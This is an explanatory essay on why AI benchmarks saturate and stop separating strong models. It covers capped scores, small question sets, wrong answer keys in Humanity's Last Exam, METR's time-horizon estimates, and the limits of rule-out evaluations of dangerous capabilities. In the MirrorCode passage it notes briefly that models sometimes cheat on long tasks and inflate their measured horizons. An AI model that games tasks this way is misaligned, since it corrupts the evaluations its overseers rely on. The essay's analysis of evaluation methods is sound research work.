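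Disagreement among graders can have a similar effect. Two human experts agreed on only 71% of GDPval's comparisons. Suppose graders could only choose "better" or "worse", and each picked the truly better work about 82% of the time, independently of the others. Two of them would then agree about 71% of the time, and a system whose work was better on every task would win 82% of comparisons instead of 100%. Real graders probably agree more when the difference is obvious, and GDPval's ties raise the published rates, so a system could score above 82%. But some of GPT-5.5's remaining 15% may be losses that another grader would have scored as wins.

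### At least as good as a freelancer

The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, measures the share of projects on which an AI's work is at least as good as a freelancer's. Experts make this yes-or-no judgment from the standpoint of a reasonable client. The index contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, such as product animations and apartment designs. The freelancers reported an average of 29 hours per project, and the clients paid an average of $600.

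When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported a top score of 4%, by Claude Opus 4.6. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

At these levels the total still distinguishes the models well. But each project has a maximum score, and Fable 5.2 has already reached it on 41% of them. Its score on those projects would be the same whether its work was barely acceptable or far better than the freelancer's. A model would also gain no points by going from useless to almost acceptable on every project, but the next small improvement might then raise its score by tens of points. This may explain part of the jump from 4% to 41%.

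Fable 5.2 is also closer to parity with the freelancers than its score of 41.3% suggests. If a second freelancer, exactly as good as the first, redid all 240 projects, the judges would prefer each version about equally often, so the second freelancer would pass on about half the projects, plus some for ties. But Fable 5.2 probably fails in different ways from a human colleague.

### Why researchers cap scores anyway

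ARC Prize had a good reason for its cap. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a level that takes people 20 actions and that an AI finishes in two by exploiting a flaw in the game. Without the cap, the squared formula would give that level a score of 100. Even if it were the tutorial of a five-level game, with a weight of only 1/15, it would add 6.7 to the game's score, where a perfect game scores 1. A model that found one bug by chance could then outrank a model that had mastered every game. This is partly due to the squaring, which spreads out the scores of models below the human baseline but exaggerates differences above it just as strongly.

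Taking the logarithm of the score would reduce the effect of extreme results. In the example with a baseline of 60 actions, the uncapped score for six actions is 23 times the score for 29. On a logarithmic scale, it would be about three times as large. The better AI would still score higher, and one lucky level would still distort the overall score, but much less. However, a logarithmic score would be harder to explain than a percentage of human performance.

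Human-relative scores are easy to understand, which matters for a benchmark that journalists and policymakers will quote. Dividing by human performance also puts different tasks on the same scale. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50, so a plain count of actions would mostly measure performance on the long levels. ARC Prize's stated purpose is to measure the remaining gap between AI and human learning. A score that stops at 100% is reasonable for that purpose, because a model that learns as efficiently as people do has no gap left to measure.

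How much information capping loses depends on what data the researchers keep. ARC Prize counts a model's actions before capping its score, so it can use the counts to compare two models that both score 100%. GDPval's graders rate the AI's work only as better than, as good as or worse than the human's, and write down their reasons. Those reasons don't measure how much better the AI's work was, so finding that out would require paying experts to grade it again, at more than an hour per comparison.

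## Why do fixed question sets stop separating strong systems?

A test with a fixed list of questions can stop separating strong systems even without an imposed cap on scores. Once a system answers nearly all the questions correctly, a better system can improve on its score only on the few it missed. This now happens quickly, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks for language models as "created and solved with clockwork regularity". Well before the best systems reach 100%, chance and errors in the answer key can make their scores hard to interpret.

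### Four questions out of 198

GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, has 198 questions. If one system can answer 95% of questions like these and a better one 97%, the better system will get about four more right on average. Luck in which questions were chosen could reverse that order, because each system would score slightly higher or lower on a different 198 questions of the same kind.

The usual measure of this luck is the standard error. For a system with accuracy s on a test of n questions, it is

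√(s(1 − s) ÷ n)

which gives 1.5 percentage points for the first system and 1.2 for the second. The standard error of the difference between them is about 2.0 points (the square root of the sum of the two squares), so the true difference of 2 points is only about one standard error. If the systems' mistakes are independent, the better one scores higher on about 81% of such tests, the two tie on 6%, and the weaker one comes out ahead on 13%. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors, which would take about 770 questions. Running the same test again averages out the randomness in a system's own answers, but it doesn't add questions.

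As scores approach 100%, the differences between systems shrink faster than the standard error does. The smaller standard error can still make results look more precise. In each row of this table, the second system makes half as many mistakes as the first on a 198-question test.

| Accuracy of the two systems | Difference in points | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
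|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 25 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 96% and 98% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

*SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) used 47 planning tasks to test whether an AI agent plans better for a user when it sees examples of how that user applied each preference in the past. The examples raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 0.002. Claude already had perfect scores on 35 of the 47 tasks without the examples, which left little room for improvement. The experiment could nominally detect smaller effects on Claude than on the other models, but only because scores so close to the maximum vary little. Shah considers the number of perfect scores more informative than the smallest detectable effect in that case.

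Esposito and Zhang's simple mathematical model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) assumes that a question separates systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability. They all get much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. Most of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 are too easy to separate its top five models. Akhtar and colleagues list scores from 98.2% to 99.2% for these models, so each missed between four and nine problems, and all five must have solved at least 460 problems in common.

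### How tightly the leaders bunch

To turn saturation into a number, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the first and fifth systems and divide it by its standard error. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores,

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five leaders are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, the gap is 1.0 point and the standard error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

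The researchers computed the index for 60 text-based benchmarks. Of these, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they call high saturation, and 14 of those 29 had at least 0.9, which they call very high. The paper's "nearly half" includes both categories.

That count depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root, so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. This treats MATH-500 as a test of about 22 questions and gives it a standard error of 3.4 points, compared with 0.7 under the usual formula. The last column below repeats the calculation for the paper's five worked cases using the full number of questions.

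| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Published index | Index with the full number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

Some inflation of the standard error is reasonable, because leaderboards often mix results from different test set-ups. But using the square root of the number of questions inflates it a lot. The paper treats the leaders as statistically similar if they are within 1.96 standard errors of each other. By that rule, even the leaders on Humanity's Last Exam would count as similar, although they are 11.4 points apart on 2,500 questions. In the paper's own check using the full number of questions, only 18.3% of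 benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the ranking is more trustworthy than the figure of 29.

The leaders on a saturated test should also be near its ceiling, but the index doesn't measure how close they are. For most tests nobody knows the highest achievable score, so Akhtar and colleagues estimate it using the top model's score, which automatically puts that model at the estimated ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, has the highest index in the table even though its leaders score only about 79%. The researchers describe that case as stagnation, but the index alone doesn't distinguish stagnation from reaching the test's true ceiling.

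Because the index is defined without human baselines, anyone with the same leaderboard and formula will get the same result. But the index can't distinguish systems that have mastered a task from systems that are all stuck on it. Reporting a human baseline alongside the index would help. If LiveBench's leaders bunched at 79% and experts scored 95%, the models would probably share a weakness. If careful experts also scored only 79%, the questions or the answer key would be the first thing to check.

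### Old tests and secret tests

The study tested six common beliefs about which benchmarks saturate faster.

| Supposedly faster to saturate | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Public tests, compared with private ones | No meaningful difference, but only 4 of the 60 were private |
| English-only tests | More often saturated, but also older (48.9 months on average, against 32.9) |
| Tests that people did not write | Some support: expert-written tests were less saturated at similar ages |
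| Multiple-choice and other closed formats | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests | Age mattered in the joint analysis; use did not once age was included |
| Tests built from templates | No significant difference |

Age is a weaker predictor than the paper's summary suggests. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that is not statistically significant. Age stood out only in a regression on all the properties, where age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of size comes partly from how the index is calculated, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index.

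Akhtar and colleagues think that older tests saturate because developers have had years to optimize their models for them, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. The data would also fit a simpler explanation, that the older tests have easier questions because people wrote them to challenge weaker systems.

This would also explain why secrecy didn't help. Keeping questions private stops a model from memorizing the answers, but it doesn't make easy questions harder. The sample included only four private benchmarks, though, which is too few to rule out that secrecy delays saturation somewhat.

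### What 95% can mean

Suppose several models all score about 95% on a test. They may have mastered the task and lost the last few points to slips, in which case researchers can move on. They may instead differ in ability, but the test is too coarse to show it, like the one with 198 questions. More questions, especially harder ones, would then separate them. A third possibility is that the models are answering every question correctly and 5% of the answer key is wrong.

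In that last case, a perfect system scores about 95%, because the grader marks it wrong on every question with a bad key. If a share e of the keys is wrong, a system with true accuracy a scores about a × (1 − e), plus whatever it gains when its mistakes match the key's. With 5% wrong keys, a system that is right 90% of the time scores about 85.5%. More accurate systems lose more points to wrong keys, and those points are a larger share of all the points they lose. At a true accuracy of 90%, about a third of the lost points come from the key, and at 99% more than four fifths do. A system can score well above 95% only by repeating the key's errors, and a later section covers tests where repeating them puts worse systems ahead.

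Telling these explanations apart requires reading the questions that the leading systems missed. Physicists did this for the physics benchmarks described earlier and found that much of the models' apparent weakness came from the tests. Programming tests have a similar problem. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, in the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, many of the tasks that models fail most often have automatic checks that reject working solutions.

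### Auditing Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known attempt to stay ahead of saturation. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in early 2025, when leading models scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, according to the *Nature* version of their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The finished test has 2,500 questions written by experts. Its developers rejected any question that leading models of the time could answer (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

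That filter kept the test hard, but it also tended to keep questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of them correctly. Of the 950 questions with correct keys, the filter removes 760 and leaves 190. It removes hardly any of the 50 with wrong keys, because a model's correct answer doesn't match the key and is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21% (50 out of 240), unless human reviewers catch them.

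Auditors found many errors in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's makers partly replicated the result, according to an encyclopedia entry of the same name. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models tried each question up to eight times, and a team at Alibaba made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two independent groups of experts proposed repairs for faulty questions that seemed fixable, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain, often because checking them would need rarer expertise.

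These numbers don't mean that three quarters of the keys were wrong, since an uncertain question may be fine and some revisions may have fixed only the explanation that accompanies an answer. The models' scores give a better idea of the extent of the errors. Eight leading models gained 7–10 points overall on the corrected test, and 30–40 points on questions whose wording or key had been wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they make up very roughly a quarter of the test.

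Top scores have meanwhile risen quickly from 8% in early 2025. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists 46.4% as the best of Scale AI's results on May 1, 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. If a quarter of the original questions mark correct answers wrong, a system that answered every one of them correctly would score about 75%. That estimate is too rough to show that Fable 5.2 has reached the ceiling, and a model can still match the key on some faulty questions. Still, the missing 26 points are not a reliable measure of the human knowledge that the model lacks.

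The saturation index did not detect this problem. It was 0.22, the lowest of the five worked cases, because the leading models' scores were well spread out. Wrong keys lower every model's score, so they can make the top of the scale unreachable while leaving the ranking mostly intact. The models' confidence was a better warning sign, since Zhai and colleagues found that it was strongly associated with errors in the question or key. Auditors could start with the questions where models' confident answers are marked wrong.

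The makers of the benchmark have responded with HLE-Rolling, which they correct regularly, and HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes HLE-Diamond as half reasoning and half knowledge, and now lists the original exam and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests. The company measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond in October 2026. That score isn't comparable with Fable 5.2's 74.2%, because the models, the questions and the access to tools all differ. For two models scoring near 68%, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2 points, so HLE-Diamond can reliably separate models that are 4 or 5 points apart.

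Many of the newer tests in Artificial Analysis's index have far fewer tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which models work at a computer's command line, has 66, and the hard part of the physics test CritPt v2 has 40. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench three times and CritPt five times. Even with these repeats, a single task is worth 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.5 on CritPt, so these tests may stop separating the leading models while several hard tasks remain unsolved.

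### Easy questions, strict marking

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses questions that most people find easy and makes the rule for success stricter instead of making the questions harder. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a task. Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on repeated attempts.

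On single attempts, the top five of 18 models scored between 96% and 98%. Under the strict rule, which requires a model to get a whole family of questions right every time, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also writes that the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time", but that is its failure rate under the strict rule. On single attempts it fails 2% to 4% of the time.

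The stricter rule spreads the models out because small error rates accumulate. A model that succeeds on each attempt independently with probability p succeeds on all k attempts with probability pᵏ. If a family takes 16 attempts, four for each version, a model that is right 96% of the time would pass 52% of families, and one that is right 98% of the time would pass 72%. The real models did better because their failures cluster. About 73% of wrong answers were on visual perception, so a model can fail a few visual families repeatedly and still pass most of the others.

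The range among the top five grew from 2 points to 12, but this overstates the improvement in separation, because each family now yields one result instead of four and scores around 85% vary more by chance than scores around 97%. If we treat prompts and families as independent, the gap between the best and worst of the five grew from about 1.9 standard errors to 2.9, which is enough to tell those two apart but not to rank systems with neighboring scores.

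The strict rule measures reliability. All five models score 100% under a lenient rule that gives them four tries, so each can do these tasks. The strict score shows how consistently they do so, which matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. But it doesn't measure whether a model can do anything harder, so a system that could also prove new theorems would score no higher than one that couldn't, if both were equally consistent on these tasks.

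The sample of easy tasks is also biased toward ones that models fail, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts. A person who answered 99% of attempts correctly and made errors at random would get all 16 right in only 85% of families, about the same as the top five models. Requiring all 16 to be right still leaves a ceiling. A model that was right on 99.9% of attempts would pass 98% of families, and the leaders would bunch together again.

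## What happens when difficulty is measured in human working time?

METR's time horizon expresses AI capability as a task length, measured in hours of human work, so it has no upper limit like the 100% cap on a percentage score. But estimating it requires tasks that models fail, and in 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed.

### From timed professionals to a curve

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years' experience on average. It asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. If METR has no successful time for a task, a researcher estimates its length.

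These professionals come to each task without background knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

The AI then attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails. According to a METR research note from March 2026 on its modelling assumptions, the fitted curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time. That is the same as giving the odds of success on a task of length t as

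p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)^β

where p is the probability of success, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones, so that 16 related tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

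METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, which gives these predictions:

| Human working time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

A model can have a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length without having an even chance on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

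### Why the estimate needs failures

If a system passes every task, a horizon of 100 hours fits its results better than one of 50 hours, and 1,000 hours fits better still. No finite value fits best, so the estimate increases without limit. To prevent this, METR would have to assume in advance that very long horizons are unlikely, and the estimate would then depend on that assumption.

Until March 2026, METR's method penalized the curve's slope rather than the horizon. This favored flatter curves, which made the strongest models' horizons longer. For example, if a model succeeds 80% of the time on 70-minute tasks, its success rate falls to 50% on tasks of about 12 hours with a slope of 0.6, and about 19 hours with a slope of 0.5.

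A few failures make the estimate finite but not reliable. Suppose a suite has only five tasks near the limit of a system's ability, each 16 hours long, and the system tries each once. The table below shows the estimate for each number of passes if the slope is 0.6 and we use only these five results. The last column gives the chance of each result for a system whose true horizon is 16 hours.

| Tasks passed | Estimated horizon | Chance of this result |
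|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 hours | 16% |
| 2 | 8 hours | 31% |
| 3 | 31 hours | 31% |
| 4 | 161 hours | 16% |
| 5 | No finite value | 3% |

One lucky pass can multiply the estimate by four or five. In practice, METR also uses results from many shorter tasks, which makes the estimate more stable. But those tasks can help only if the curve has the same shape at lengths where METR has little data.

### How long was Opus 4.6's horizon?

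In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks that raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR already acknowledged in the release announcement that the suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

Within weeks, Opus 4.6 proved hard to measure precisely on the new suite. METR first estimated its time horizon at 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval that reached 98 hours, according to the newsletter Natural20. On March 3, METR removed the slope penalty, which it regarded as a mistake, and this lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the new 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.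 She now considered that forecast much too conservative.

The March research note tried other reasonable ways to analyze the same model's results.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| First published estimate | 14 h 30 min |
| Without the slope penalty | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
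| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The 9-hour figure is the strangest because it came from improving Opus 4.6's record. The researcher changed the data so that the model passed every short task, and its horizon fell by three hours. In the real data, the model had occasionally failed tasks that take people only minutes. A steep curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitting method chose a flatter curve. That curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which made the horizon longer.

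A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changed most models' horizons by only 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. This was mainly because of RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had succeeded on 0–50% of its attempts at four of them. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 86% of its attempts at one of the four and on all of its attempts at the other three. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks suggested that the model had not memorized them. Opus 4.6 may simply be unusually good at this kind of work.

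Task lengths are uncertain too. The note estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated lengths are disproportionately ones that METR overestimated, which probably makes the best models' horizons too long. To correct for this, the researcher added extra random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. The researcher cautions against relying heavily on the exact results.

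Another correction has the opposite effect. METR ignores failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task would probably have taken them longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. So the adjusted figures in the table aren't necessarily more accurate than METR's.

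METR next evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and published the result in May, along with its notice about measurements above 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite were at least 16 hours long.

Mythos Preview's interval isn't more trustworthy just because it was narrower than Opus 4.6's. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks, none of which takes more than 30 hours. The part of the interval between 30 and 55 hours therefore depends on the shape of the curve, with no tasks to check it against.

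### The trend is more reliable than the horizons

METR's best-known result, the rate at which horizons grow, is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in human timings shifted the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3, but if every horizon is twice as long as it should be, their doubling time stays the same.

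An error in human task times that grows with task length would change the trend. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original time horizon paper, relays such a concern from his METR colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so if researchers consistently misjudge how long these tasks take, METR may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short.

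A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes of human working time. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

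Horizons also differ between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually than for software tasks, partly because models interpret images poorly. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### The November update

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes METR's November 20 update, citing The Information. According to the update, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier estimate for Opus 4.6, since at that rate a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 46 hours by September, when Astra's first benchmark results appeared.

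The longer tasks that METR added in this update restored some room to measure stronger models, but most still have checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that the update also included open-ended tasks that depend on judgment, and that models remained weaker on these. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify work will remain difficult to establish.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that horizons on real work are much shorter. He calculates that METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He converted scores on another capability index into METR-style horizons instead of using METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. It is more certain that horizons on real work are shorter, because OpenAI itself reported that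 its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

The meaning of a horizon of several months is also unclear. METR's original tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length require collaboration. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could take over a person's role on a three-year project, given ordinary feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job without help. No task in the suite he describes involves a conversation with a human, so the data can't show which is true.

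The scale has no finite value for a system that fully matches people. If an AI could do everything that people can do, however long it took them, its success rate would never fall to 50%. Kwa finds this a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. A still more capable system would also have an infinite horizon, so the scale wouldn't distinguish them. The scale also doesn't measure how well or how fast a system does a task, because each attempt either passes or fails.

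### Paying people to work for 3,200 hours

To extend the scale properly, METR needs longer tasks and people to complete them. Suppose it wants 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours, with two human timings per task. That takes 3,200 hours of skilled work, or 80 forty-hour weeks. If half of all attempts fail, the total doubles, because METR uses only the successful ones.

The human working time needed would then grow as quickly as the models' horizons. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. The equivalent tasks a year later would take 320 hours each, and timing them would take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. Each person would also need eight weeks to finish a task, so the timings would be ready well after the release of the model they were meant to measure.

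Kwa writes that building tasks and timing people were very expensive, so the team did only as much as a sound result required. Guessing how long a task takes costs far less, but the guesses are less accurate than timings, and researchers have little to check them against because few people have finished comparable tasks.

Some long tasks are at least easy to grade. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an AI has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes current agents completing MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Researchers can easily check whether an AI succeeded, but they still need people to find out how many hours the task would take a human. Models also sometimes cheat on long tasks, which inflates their measured time horizons if METR's reviewers don't notice.

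### Why passing a test can't rule anything out

AI developers and outside evaluators also use hard tasks for rule-out evaluations, which are meant to show that a system lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose a company wants to show that its model can't run a month-long research project on its own, so it gives the model day-long pieces of one. If the model fails them, it almost certainly can't do the whole project. But if it passes, the company still doesn't know whether it can do a month's work.

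The statistics are just as lopsided. If a model fails all of 38 tasks, researchers can be 95% confident that it would succeed on no more than about 8% of similar tasks. If it passes 37 of them, the upper limit is 99.9%, which rules out almost nothing. Even the 8% limit applies only to tasks like the ones tested.

A short time horizon doesn't rule out danger either, because 50% is the wrong success rate for that purpose. Kwa counts a month of work as 167 hours. The curve fitted to Opus 4.6 gives it about a one-in-six chance of completing a task that long, which would be alarming if the task were dangerous and someone could run the model repeatedly. That prediction goes far beyond the longest tasks METR had at the time, so it may be badly wrong, but the data couldn't exclude it.

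METR reached this limit with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR reported that with these it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities" of the model and would need more hard tasks.

METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, on a more open-ended task, focus on poorly chosen measures of success. The results also fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic had supplied a little more evidence. This evidence reasonably supports METR's judgment, but it doesn't measure the limit of the model's abilities.

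In the system card for Mythos 5 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic judged the model to be well below its human engineers at automated AI research and on the expected trendline, and described METR's testing as consistent with this. That is accurate, but because the test had no upper bound, it would also have been consistent with a considerably stronger model. Anthropic made nearly the same argument for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The argument from the trend is also weak because a model can be exactly on trend and still be the first to cross a dangerous threshold.

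### Asking sixteen colleagues

Anthropic had already faced the same problem with Opus 4.6 in February. The model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

A survey doesn't run out of difficult tasks, and people who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that benchmarks miss. But even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random, a result of zero out of 16 would be compatible with as many as 17% of staff disagreeing. Employees also know what their answers are for, and their employer benefits if they judge the model safe to release. And they have to predict what engineers could achieve with the model in three months, which they can't observe.

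People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI tools increased the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times, but METR gave reasons to doubt figures that large. An alternative is to time people as they work with different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did this and found a 1.8-fold speed-up with the newer model over the older one.

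Expert grading can still support a rule-out if its scale has room left at the top. In a test of biological risk, teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on a demanding project, and graders estimated how long the work would have taken without it. The estimate was 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to a system card passage quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is evidence of something the teams still couldn't do with the model's help. Mowshowitz agrees that the model stayed below the threshold, but complains that Anthropic doesn't specify what result would have crossed it, and instead collects data and then goes by "vibes". Without a figure set in advance, scores can rise with every model and each increase can look too small to matter.

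### From what a model can do to how fast research moves

By September 2026, METR relied much less on its own tests. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, it mainly used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and added only a few evaluations of its own. This gave METR far more evidence than it could have collected itself in its ten business days of access to the model.

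Later that month, METR also changed the question for Opus 5.5. It tried to judge whether AI would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether it had already done so while the company was developing the model. Both questions use the earlier pace of research as their reference point, so METR doesn't need to find a task that the model fails.

METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2, published in November, combined both approaches. (Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards.) METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on a strong result on one task, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, along with a questionnaire and an interview. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but stressed that it was uncertain about this. Anthropic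 could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

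Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model requires stronger precautions, now also uses a doubling as a threshold. It defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's public findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing that same week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Mowshowitz also rejects the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold.

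An interval of 1.3 to 3 can't settle this dispute, since it includes values both below and above two. Such a threshold also gives less warning than a rule-out evaluation was meant to. Anthropic can act on a forecast of a doubling, but if it waits to observe one, research will have sped up before the company responds.

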